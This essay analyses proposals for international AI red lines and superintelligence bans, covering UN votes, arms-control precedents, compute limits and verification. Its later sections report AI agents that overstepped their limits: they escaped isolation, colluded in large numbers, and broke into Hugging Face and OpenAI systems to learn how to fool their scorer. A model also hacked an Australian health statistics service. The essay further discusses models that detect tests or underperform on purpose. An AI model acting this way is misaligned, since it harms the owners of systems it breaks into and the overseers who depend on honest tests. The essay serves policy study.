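The campaign's claim about JD Vance is the hardest to reconcile with his record. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. He may have since come to favour binding international rules, but the government he serves in has voted against them. Readers who know his Paris speech may reasonably trust the campaign's other claims less.

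The campaign also says that Trump and Xi discussed the need for guardrails when they met in 2026. They may well have, but Trump's post about guardrails came after that meeting, and discussing limits falls far short of accepting them.

### Lines that states have already accepted

Governments have accepted some limits. The campaign lists these to show that negotiators wouldn't start from nothing, but they differ greatly in legal force.

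| Limit | Who accepted it | Legal force | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: bans on social scoring, subliminal manipulation and several other uses | The EU's 27 members | Law, with fines that can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover | Regulators and courts |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024): AI must respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | States that ratify it | Binding on them, but with no list of forbidden systems | The member states, through reports to one another |
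| UNESCO recommendation (2021): no AI for social scoring or mass surveillance | All 193 members at the time | None | Governments report on themselves |
| Biden–Xi statement (2024): people keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | United States and China | None; a later leader can drop it | Nobody |
| General Assembly resolution 80/23 (2025): human control over nuclear command systems | 118 states | None | Nobody |

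The EU's prohibitions are the only ones on the list that a company could be fined for violating. They apply to anyone who sells in the EU, including American and Chinese developers, but the AI Act exempts military and national security uses.

The UNESCO recommendation has much less international support than the campaign suggests. The campaign emphasises that all 193 members adopted it, but the United States had left UNESCO in 2018 and didn't return until 2023, so it never voted for the text. It has since announced that it will leave again at the end of 2026. China accepted the recommendation, but the text is only advisory, and no court or inspector can hold China to it.

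Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's statement is probably the most valuable of these, since it is the only one that the two leading AI powers made together. The campaign overstates it a little. Its example of a nuclear red line covers launch authority and "critical command-and-control decisions", and it says the two countries have already agreed on this principle, but Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A system that recommended targets, or told a president that missiles were on their way, could heavily influence that decision while still leaving a person to make it.

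Most recently, in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. The Americans called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese called them an AI dialogue, which fits Trump's habit of saying "super intelligence" when he means AI. The two governments announced no prohibitions. The incident channel may still be useful, because a government that hears about a rival's runaway system is less likely to mistake it for a deliberate attack. It could also help rivals learn how far they can trust each other's reports, which they would need to know before signing anything stricter.

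### How nuclear-armed states voted on nuclear command

Governments are unlikely to find an easier red line to agree on than keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions. The General Assembly's first attempt to write it down is therefore a good test of what happens when states try to put a principle into words.

Mexico proposed the resolution. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, passed it in October and November 2025 by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (United Nations, 2025) lists the nine opponents: Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States.

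Six of the nine countries that voted against the resolution have nuclear weapons. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained, as the Singapore institute RSIS notes in *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*. So none of the nuclear-armed states, whose conduct the resolution addressed, voted for it.

The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) isn't extreme. The Assembly demanded that until nuclear weapons are eliminated, people keep "control and oversight" over the systems that command them, including systems that use AI. But a nuclear-armed government that agreed about launch decisions might still dislike two features of the text. The demand covers command, control and communications as a whole, which is much broader than the Biden–Xi wording. In the first paragraph, the Assembly also called the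 total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, and governments that rely on nuclear deterrence don't like voting for that.

India's position supports this reading. It had declined to vote for the resolution, but in October 2026 its delegate expressed the resolution's central idea. The delegate told the Assembly that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

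The United States had a broader objection. Its delegation said another 2025 resolution, on military AI in general, risked "creating a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* treats the vote on nuclear command as part of the same outlook. If that's the reason, rewording the resolution wouldn't help, because Washington would object to the UN deciding the question. The military AI resolution passed by 167 to 5, so the United States is nearly isolated on that subject. But Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't binding, so its isolation has few consequences.

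The vote shows that a state can accept a principle and still refuse a particular version of it, especially one that other countries wrote. The Indian think tank ORF, in *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), calls the resolution a cautious move towards reducing risk, limited by rivalry and the divide between countries with and without nuclear weapons. This is discouraging for the Global Call, which hopes to reach agreement through the UN, but somewhat more encouraging for anyone who wants Washington and Beijing to agree on wording of their own.

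The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026, according to the text reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). Autonomous weapons have a similar history. In 2025 the Assembly backed further work on them by 164 votes to 6, with Russia, Israel and the United States among the opponents and China abstaining. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports almost the same number in favour the next time, apparently in October 2026. Support is broad but hasn't grown, because almost every state willing to vote yes already does.

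### The nuclear ban treaty

Supporters of red lines and of a superintelligence ban both draw on arms control. The Global Call's organisers list half a dozen treaties. Their most important claim when the United States opposes an agreement is that coalitions of middle powers and campaigners "can produce binding instruments even when the largest military powers refuse to join". They cite the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons and the Mine Ban Treaty as examples.

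That's literally true of both. But a binding agreement need not change what the absent powers do, and the nuclear ban treaty has not changed much. It was adopted in 2017 and came into force in 2021, and it grew only from 74 parties in October 2025 to 75 in December 2026. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the treaty's first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026. The parties called on those states to keep nuclear weapons under human control and warned about AI in command systems.

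They also adopted a declaration that rejects nuclear deterrence as a "fallacy", Jiji Press reports in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*. Meanwhile, the number of warheads in the world is rising for the first time in decades.

Melissa Parke, who leads the campaign behind the treaty, argues that it affects the nuclear powers anyway. She notes that around the time of the conference, Britain opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests and France extended compensation for victims of its own tests. The treaty may have contributed to these changes, but they deal with damage from past tests, and neither country gave up any weapons.

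If AI followed this model, countries that don't build frontier systems would promise never to build dangerous ones, and countries that do build frontier systems would not join. The treaty might slowly make dangerous systems less respectable, but advocates of a ban on superintelligence think there may be only a few years to act, so a treaty that takes decades to change opinion would be of little use to them.

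### Mines, and a treaty that the powerful wanted

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 is a better precedent for the campaign. Most of the world joined, and governments that stayed out came under some pressure to follow it anyway. The United States never joined, but it hardly used anti-personnel mines for decades. In the General Assembly in December 2025, 159 states voted to promote the treaty, 19 abstained, and only Russia voted against.

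Mines are cheap and not very important to a large army, though, and the countries most worried about a war have begun to leave the treaty. Finland, Estonia and Latvia withdrew because they border Russia, which never accepted the ban. All three signed the September call for control of frontier AI. The United States sent mines to Ukraine in 2024. A government can give up a weapon that its neighbour keeps as long as it feels safe, and may change its mind when it doesn't. Under a ban on offensive cyber AI that China rejected, American allies in Asia would be in the same position as Finland, and they could face cyberattacks even in peacetime.

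The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted since 1970 and has had much more effect on which countries have nuclear weapons. Only a handful have acquired them since, and Do Hung Viet, who presided over the 2026 review, credits the treaty with helping to prevent their spread. The treaty worked largely because the United States and the Soviet Union wanted it. They kept their own weapons, other countries promised not to acquire any, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected those countries. In return, the nuclear powers promised to share civilian nuclear technology and to negotiate disarmament.

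Many countries think the nuclear powers have broken the second promise. The 2026 review conference ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). RTTNews' *Number Of Nuclear Warheads On The Rise, UN Chief Warns* (2026) reports that the two conferences before it also failed.

The treaty's success is an awkward precedent for AI, because it restrained only the countries that didn't already have the dangerous technology. The United States and China might well like an AI version, in which they would keep their frontier laboratories and everyone else would accept inspections in return for access to safe models. This would help against some dangers, such as a smaller state or a terrorist group building a system for designing pathogens. It would do almost nothing about loss of control, because American and Chinese companies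 would still be building the most capable systems, which are the most likely to escape. It would also offend the 79 countries that had just voted for a resolution against AI monopolies.

### If the United States or China refuses

If the United States or China rejects an AI rule, the rule's effect depends on whether other countries can impose serious consequences for refusing. Members of the nuclear ban treaty, such as Austria, can't do this to the United States, because it doesn't need their permission to maintain its warheads and doesn't sell warheads to their consumers.

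AI companies need foreign customers, which is the best reason to think that a coalition of middle powers could achieve more with AI than with nuclear weapons. The EU's AI Act already binds American developers that want to sell in Europe. A group that included the EU, Canada, Australia and Singapore could refuse to admit any frontier model unless its developer had let inspectors check how it was built and tested. The Montreal Protocol, another of the campaign's precedents, worked partly this way. Its members agreed in 1987 to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and also restricted trade in them with countries outside the agreement, so staying out was costly. But the United States was one of its main supporters, and industry soon had substitutes to sell.

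Some members of such a coalition also supply things the developers can't do without. The Netherlands, whose prime minister signed the September call, is home to the company that makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips. This gives this small country far more influence over AI than it has over nuclear weapons.

This power over the market doesn't extend to a system that a company or an army uses only on its own computers, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A European ban on imports would also hurt European businesses that rely on American models, and Washington could retaliate. The dependence on American infrastructure that CSIS describes would make such a coalition harder to form each year.

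The campaign's claim that middle powers can write a rule is more convincing than its suggestion that the rule would be enough. For red lines on uses of AI that have little commercial or military value, the absence of one big power may not matter much. A ban on social scoring, for example, protects Europeans whether or not China adopts it. But a big power's absence matters a great deal for red lines on cyberattacks and self-improvement, where the two leading powers are racing each other. A treaty that included only one of them would probably lose that one too.

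The bilateral talks are therefore the most likely place for a first agreement between the two governments, although outsiders would have little say in it. They could begin by turning the 2024 statement on nuclear decisions into a signed commitment. Neither would give up much, and it would test whether Trump objects to limits on AI in general or only to limits that the UN helps write. A red line on something both countries want to build would be harder, since each would need to check what the other was doing inside its data centres.

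## Can either rule be defined and checked?

Governments would have to define a forbidden AI system before inspectors could look for one in another country's data centre. Drafters have tried three kinds of definition, which compare a system's abilities with people's, describe the harm it could do, or limit the computing power used to train it. The bill from Sanders and Casar uses all three, which is sensible because each goes wrong in a different way.

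### Comparing AI with people

Defining superintelligence by comparison with human ability comes closest to what most people mean by the word, but a court would struggle to apply the definition. The American bill covers AI that outperforms people "across most domains", according to the release that Orlando Advocate reprinted. Suppose a system beats the best people at mathematics, programming, law and medicine, but loses to them at managing a team, teaching small children, negotiating and comforting the bereaved. It outperforms people in four of the eight domains, so it is legal. If the regulator splits mathematics into algebra, geometry and statistics, the same system outperforms people in six of ten domains and is banned.

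Defining superintelligence as superiority at everything avoids that problem but creates a worse one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, describes superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Read strictly, this would exclude a system that could outwit every army but remained bad at a single unrelated task. MIRI's researchers use the phrase to say what they fear, but they don't rely on it for enforcement. Their treaty instead limits computing power and research.

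Small changes in wording can also greatly change what a rule covers, as when the American sponsors dropped the word "match" from "match or exceed". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of exaggerated claims about AI, objected to the earlier version on the day the sponsors announced it (Marcus, 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). He had told the Senate in 2023 that the United States needed an AI agency, and he could accept a pause lasting years, but he thought a permanent ban by one country went too far.

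However superintelligence is defined, testers can compare a system with people only once it exists, and a developer planning a new model can only guess how it will score. So a rule that relies on this comparison can stop a company from selling a superintelligence, but it needs some earlier warning sign to stop the company from building one.

### Describing the harm

ControlAI's draft of the British bill defines superintelligence by its ability to defeat the state's own authorities, so it needs no list of domains. But whether a system meets that definition also depends on the authorities' defences. If Britain repaired the weak points in its military networks, an unchanged system might no longer count as a superintelligence there, though it might still count as one against a smaller country's police. A treaty that used this definition would need to specify which country's defences to measure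 systems against.

Nobody can test for this directly either, since no government would let an AI attack its real intelligence services as a test. Testers could get a partial answer by running exercises on copies of some networks.

That's why the draft relies so heavily on its "precursor skills", such as hacking. ControlAI would call an improvement in one of them "material" if an expert in evaluating AI, using the evidence reasonably available at the time, would consider it meaningful. The Home Secretary could name tests and scores, but courts would treat the results as evidence, not proof. Two honest experts could disagree about the same model, so a developer facing a possible life sentence would have to guess which one a jury would believe. A fixed score would be fairer to the developer but easier to evade, because a company could train a model to score just below it.

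The draft has a safeguard against careless rules. Before imposing precautions on developers, the Home Secretary would have to explain to Parliament which threat each one addresses, why it should work, and why the rules go no further than necessary. The Home Secretary would have to review this explanation at least every six months. This wouldn't make the tests more accurate, but it would let outsiders see and challenge the reasoning.

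### Counting computing power

A limit on training compute can be checked earliest. A developer has to reserve the chips in advance, and the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run give a good estimate of the total before training starts. But the total is a weak guide to what the finished model can do.

According to Landes, the American bill's pause would apply to training with more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, estimates that OpenAI used about twice that many for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and which developers have long since surpassed. By June 2025 Epoch had counted more than 30 publicly announced models above 10²⁵, and the number must be higher now. These models could apparently stay on sale during the pause, but no developer could train another above the limit, even one no better than GPT-4.

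MIRI's limit is ten times lower. Its treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Both would be legal under the American figure but exceed MIRI's limit several times over. Scher and colleagues explain that nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and that setting the limit too high would be much worse than setting it too low.

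Both limits also allow more capable models over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. MIRI's team cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold every year. If that rate held from GPT-4's release until December 2026, a developer could now match GPT-4 with about 3 × 10²³ operations, which is below even MIRI's limit. A developer who stayed just under 10²⁵ operations could train a model that would have taken about 6 × 10²⁶ in 2023, about thirty times GPT-4's total.

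Regulators who wanted to hold ability constant would therefore have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year. The American limit would fall to MIRI's in about two years. MIRI's own limit would fall to about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, below the point at which its treaty requires any monitoring. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they think monitoring those would be morally undesirable even if it were possible.

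Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. Developers now also get better answers from some models by letting them work longer on each question, which uses computing power that a limit on training doesn't count. This is why MIRI would restrict research as well as training, though its researchers say they dislike doing so.

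A compute threshold is therefore a decent way to choose which projects deserve attention, but a poor measure of how dangerous they are. The American bill relies on compute only for the pause and bases its permanent bans on what a system can do.

### Would the American bill outlaw today's AI?

Del Schlangen argued in Reason in November that it would. The bill covers superintelligence and six "precursor" traits that its drafters think "could lead to" it. It prohibits anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of these traits, including deployment inside the company that made it. The first trait is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

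Schlangen then cites the sponsors' press release, which describes AI models that can already get round restrictions to hack into computers, another trait on the list, and "automate research to build smarter AI". If the sponsors' descriptions are accurate, the bill would outlaw systems in use today. Lawyers could argue about whether a particular speed-up is great enough to count, but Schlangen points out that the word "automate" has no such qualification.

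A company's lawyers could answer that a press release isn't a legal finding, and that a model that automates some steps of research hasn't automated the whole process. They might win, but a law that can send people to prison for 20 years shouldn't leave them to learn at trial whether they broke it. The ban on possession adds to the uncertainty, because it might cover a university that keeps a copy of a model somebody else published.

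The sponsors don't seem to have answered the article directly, but their statements suggest that they would accept much of it. When Casar introduced the bill, he said it would "immediately halt" certain dangerous abilities, including the capacity of AI to develop new AI "instead of humans". Common Dreams reports that he told journalists the bill targeted recursive self-improvement. If current models already have those abilities, the rule is meant to cover them.

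The bill would also treat such systems less harshly than Schlangen's headline suggests. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, and only superintelligence itself would be destroyed. A company might therefore keep its chatbot if it could remove the hacking ability, but it is doubtful that it could do so without ruining the chatbot's ability to program.

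Some people whose work the bill would restrict support it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, says in a statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times that superintelligence could turn out wonderfully or terribly, and that people "shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, speaking only for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. Their support shows that some people inside the laboratories find the bill's aim reasonable, but their quoted remarks are about superintelligence and don't defend a ban on precursors.

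The sponsors' position is weakest where Casar's phrase differs from the bill's. Casar's phrase describes AI that develops new AI *instead of* humans, which is much rarer than AI that greatly accelerates human researchers, as the bill puts it. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee in a personal capacity, says that developers have long used AI to improve AI and that laws shouldn't treat this as a disease. But the writer would support laws everywhere against letting AI control the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight. The writer and Casar seem to agree on that narrower rule.

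Schlangen reports that Casar said on a podcast in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. The current bill uses the term only once and doesn't define it. A new bill could follow ControlAI's draft, which has a rule about human approval at each stage that inspectors could check against written records.

"Greatly accelerate" is much harder to prove. METR, which had extensive access to Anthropic, estimated that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate. According to Hyperdimensional, some people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, speaking for themselves, were still unconvinced. Some objected that the public report lacked rigour, largely because Anthropic had removed so much from it, and others that the company's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models'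 abilities. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI. If specialists with the company's cooperation can't settle how much AI has sped up research, a prosecutor without that cooperation would find it very hard to convince a jury.

### Who would say that the ban could end?

The Statement on Superintelligence would keep its proposed prohibition in place until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". It does not say who would decide that these conditions had been met, and that choice could determine whether the prohibition is lifted.

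Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Asked about AI that could outperform humans at all tasks, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Most people wouldn't call that a consensus that superintelligence is safe, but it's unclear what level of agreement would count as one. A rule could, for example, require 90% of researchers to put the risk below 1%, which would at least be measurable. The result would still depend on who took the survey, because many conference authors work for AI companies, while people who chose to specialise in AI safety are likely to be more worried than average.

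A panel would be easier to run than a survey. The UN's scientific panel on AI is an obvious candidate, though the United States voted against the appointment of its members. A panel can also weigh evidence about a particular design, which matters because scientists could agree that one system was safe while disagreeing about superintelligence in general. But governments that wanted the ban lifted could appoint members who shared their view.

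MIRI's conditions are easier to check than the statement's. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might wait for a research field with years of success in solving alignment problems, agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls against misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. Historians of science could document a record of success. But MIRI would leave the decision to an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China, the two countries most able to build superintelligence if the council approved it.

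The researchers also admit that the ban could end without anybody meeting the conditions. If leaders suspected that somebody was secretly building superintelligence, they might have to choose between living with that risk and abandoning the treaty to build their own. Stronger inspections would make leaders face that choice less often.

Public buy-in is even vaguer. If a superintelligence anywhere endangers everybody, as supporters of a ban argue, the consent of Americans isn't enough, and there is no world electorate to ask. Polls could measure opinion country by country, though the answers would depend on the wording. Votes in national parliaments are the usual substitute. A treaty that required both a panel's published approval and those votes would be much clearer than the statement, but any large parliament could then block superintelligence permanently. Signatories might disagree about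 whether that is desirable, since Stephen Fry might welcome a permanent ban and Bengio might not.

Red lines need no decision about whether to lift them, because nobody expects to. But somebody has to judge whether each powerful new model stays within them. Under the scheme scientists drew up in Venice, auditors and national regulators would have to make that judgement every few months. A ban on superintelligence lets governments put off the hardest scientific judgement, perhaps for decades, while red lines require smaller judgements of the same sort immediately.

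### Checking a limit on training

Scher and colleagues, whose paper also appeared at a 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, describe in some detail how countries that don't trust one another could enforce a ban. The United States and China would lead, and each would be allowed to gather its own evidence about the other.

Verification would start with the chips. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies can make, so inspectors could register new ones as they leave the factory. Chips already in use are a bigger problem, because some owners would refuse to come forward and each superpower would suspect the other of hiding some. Intelligence agencies and police would have to look for undeclared chips using sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which one country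 demands of another on suspicion.

Under the treaty, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 working at half its top speed in low-precision arithmetic performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, 16 of them would take about a week to reach 10²² operations, the treaty's lower threshold, and about two years to reach 10²⁴, the upper one. So an unmonitored group could secretly train a small model but not a forbidden one, unless it linked many small clusters. Sixty such clusters could in principle reach the upper threshold in under two weeks, though linking them over the internet would slow them down and the purchase of nearly a thousand chips would be hard to hide.

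The next task is to find out how the registered chips are being used. A company could go on running existing models for customers, but it couldn't train a new one above the limit. Scher and colleagues want engineers to develop tamper-resistant devices on the chips that would distinguish these uses. The devices are at an early stage of development, so inspectors would need continuing physical access to the data centres. That would put foreign inspectors close to companies' most valuable secrets, and the researchers list leaks among the drawbacks of their plan.

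Inspectors would also check the methods used in training runs between the two thresholds. Developers would have to use techniques from an approved list, and an unfamiliar algorithm would be a sign of forbidden research.

Research is the hardest part to check. MIRI's team estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers. But a researcher can develop a good idea without a data centre and keep it secret. If the checks on research failed, the limits on computing would slowly stop working too, for the reason illustrated by the threefold figure.

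Inspectors can uncover a secret project, but they can't stop a country from openly leaving the treaty. If one did, the other members would rely on export controls and sanctions, and on stronger measures if those failed. Because the treaty would let countries keep their chips, a country that quit could start a large training run quickly. Scher and colleagues say that destroying the chips and the factories could make this take a decade or more. They chose to keep them so that people could go on using today's AI. This means countries give up less under the plan, but there would be less warning if one quit.

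They believe their plan would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it when it was written, but nobody has tried it. By their estimate of progress, inspectors a year later would have to watch clusters a third of the size for the same assurance. If only the two leading countries joined, they expect the next-closest developer would catch up within a couple of years, so the plan would also have to include other countries fairly soon.

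A national ban would need a much smaller enforcement system. ControlAI's draft would make large suppliers of computing power report their total capacity and the customers who use most of it. Any supplier would have to tell the Home Secretary if it suspected that a customer was breaking the law, much as banks already report suspected money laundering. This reporting would work fairly well for companies that rent chips from a supplier, but much less well for a company that owned its data centres, since it would be reporting on itself.

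### What a test can show

Almost none of this would help inspectors check a behaviour red line. A model can learn to help with weapons even if its developers use no more chips than they declared, so someone has to test the model itself.

Testers could check the Beijing scientists' line against self-copying by putting a model in an isolated network, leaving the passwords to another server within reach, and asking it to install a working copy of itself there. If it succeeds, it has crossed the line, and nobody can reasonably dispute the result. Testers learn much less from a failure, because the model may be unable to copy itself, or they may have given it poor tools or unclear instructions and somebody else will do better next month.

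The same problem affects tests of how a model behaves in ordinary use. If a model passes 1,000 tests without a violation, testers can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about three times in 1,000. If a million users each made one request, there could still be nearly 3,000 violations. This estimate also assumes that users ask the same sorts of things as testers, which isn't true of people trying to build a weapon.

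Red lines on weapons are also hard to check because nobody can run the full test. Testers can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen with a model's help, so they use exam questions or harmless substitutes and disagree about how much the results prove.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, because test cases often look different from real work, with invented company names, very tidy files and a conveniently placed password. It could then behave well only while testers were watching, or do badly on purpose to hide an ability. This could happen without any plan to deceive, because developers reward models for scoring well, and models learn what earns a good score. After the Hugging Face attack, testers also can't assume that the equipment recording the results is safe from the system being tested.

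Testers can partly address these problems by building tests from records of real work, asking for a version of the model that its developer hasn't yet trained to refuse requests, and giving outsiders months to find what the first testers missed. Testing without the developer present, as the British draft allows, wouldn't stop a model from recognising an inspection. To rule that out, researchers would need to read a model's reasoning from its internal workings, which they can't yet do reliably.

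### Which rule is easier to check?

The answer depends on when inspectors arrive.

| Stage | Limit on training compute | Ban on AI above human ability | Behaviour red line | Use red line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Count the chips and the planned hours | Forecasts only | Forecasts only | Nothing to check |
| During training | Compare actual use with the plan | Test unfinished versions | Test unfinished versions | Nothing to check |
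| Before release | Audit the records | Dispute which tasks count | Tests can prove a breach but not its absence | Check who wants it and for what |
| After release | Too late | Too late if it can resist shutdown | Incident reports | Evidence of the forbidden act |

A compute limit is clearly the easiest of the four rules to check before training, and the only one inspectors could enforce without trusting a forecast. This helps supporters of a superintelligence ban, but only if they accept that the enforceable version forbids far more than superintelligence. It would stop companies from training another GPT-4, whereas the Statement on Superintelligence as written would not restrict today's AI.

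Once a model exists, red lines on behaviour are easier to apply than a ban based on human ability, because an inspector who sees a model copy itself doesn't need a theory of intelligence to identify a breach. But it is much easier to prove that a developer has breached a red line than that it hasn't, so the result depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. A model that hides an ability will pass if regulators have to prove a breach. If developers have to prove safety instead, as the Venice scientists want, a model whose safety is uncertain stays off the market.

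Red lines on how AI is used vary most in how easily they can be checked. Social scoring has victims who can complain. Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions may be the easiest line to accept, but no nuclear-armed state would let foreigners inspect its launch procedures, so other states would mostly have to take its word.

Governments could test these checks before agreeing on a ban. The United States and China could each open one data centre to the other's inspectors, run a mixture of permitted and forbidden work there, and see how often the inspectors could tell the two kinds of work apart. To test the checks for red lines, one team could hide an ability in a model and challenge several groups of auditors to find it. If the auditors usually failed, a clean test result would be very weak evidence that a model lacked a forbidden ability, and the case for limits that apply before training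 would be much stronger. If the data-centre inspectors also failed, neither rule could yet be checked well enough for a treaty between rivals.

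## Have the proposed red lines already been crossed, and would they be enough?

Nobody has run trials like these yet, but the events of 2026 allow a rougher test of red lines. This test uses the five that the Beijing scientists wrote in 2024, because the Global Call's signatories haven't agreed on any. No government has adopted the five, so no developer broke a law merely by crossing one, but an inspector could still check the year's events against their wording.

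Most of the evidence comes from the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. OpenAI was testing how good several models were at cyberattacks, with reduced safeguards, when agents running on them got around the controls that kept them off the internet. The agents broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model that the company never meant to release did most of the damage.

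Outsiders have checked part of this account. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI, spent six days at OpenAI and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 of free computing credit to do the analysis. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, but METR says the report notes any important removals. The investigators covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, mostly between 7 and 13 July, and didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or the extent of the damage.

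### Cyberattacks: crossed

The Beijing line forbids systems that can carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks autonomously. The July attack was autonomous by any reasonable standard. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that nobody at OpenAI had directed it and that nobody there knew about it for several days. METR found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had managed to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

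The harm is harder to judge. By OpenAI's account, the agents gained administrator-level control of several groups of Hugging Face's computers, took credentials and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI doesn't put a sum on the losses. But the scientists' red line covers what a system is able to do, and agents with that much control could have destroyed or leaked what was on the computers, so they crossed the line even though they did less harm than they could have.

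OpenAI could object that it had deliberately loosened the safeguards for the test. That defends its products better than its models, because safeguards stop customers from using an ability but leave it available to anyone who steals the model or removes the safeguards. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to the public, though Greenblatt (2026) estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that it accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

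OpenAI has since nearly conceded the point about ability. On 1 September it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks, a first for its models, and two days later it began releasing Astra with advanced hacking requests blocked. OpenAI's framework allows a developer to proceed with such a model once it has adequate safeguards, whereas the Beijing line rules out such a model altogether.

The Global Call's organisers use different wording in their example, which prohibits the "uncontrolled release" of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. OpenAI never released its internal model, which escaped, and Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure in the usual sense. A lawyer could therefore argue quite convincingly that the largest known attack by AI agents didn't breach this prohibition.

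Models have also hacked without being told to. SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely*, a Czech report, describes how OpenAI models in training in June entered the websites of several Australian public bodies without permission. In the worst case, a model was asked about public spending on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. When it couldn't find the figure, it broke into a Medicare statistics service and downloaded internal files and credentials. OpenAI says the model didn't reach patients' records.

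### Power seeking: arguably crossed

The scientists' second red line prohibits actions by a system that "unduly" increase its power and influence. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. Between 13 and 19 July, agents turned back to OpenAI's networks and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. Nobody had authorised this, so "unduly" seems fair.

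METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how their test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, which doesn't look like a desire to rule. Many had tasks that couldn't be solved honestly. Before the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

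The red line's wording doesn't mention motives, though. Of 533 other agents that had already been in contact with the group for some hours, more than 90% also soon joined the attack, although their recorded reasoning shows they recognised it was outside their assignment.

A defender could still say that "power and influence" means power over people and institutions, and that controlling some computers for a few days falls short of it. The scientists gave no definition that would settle this, so the answer is "arguably". An earlier METR report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), examined agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its finding that such agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. OpenAI's agents did much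 of this in July.

### Weapons: arguably crossed, but only for experts

The best evidence about novices is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without help from language models. Those with AI help weren't significantly more likely to complete the whole set. This is decent evidence that the mid-2025 models used in the trial hadn't crossed the red line, but nobody has published a comparable trial of 2026 models.

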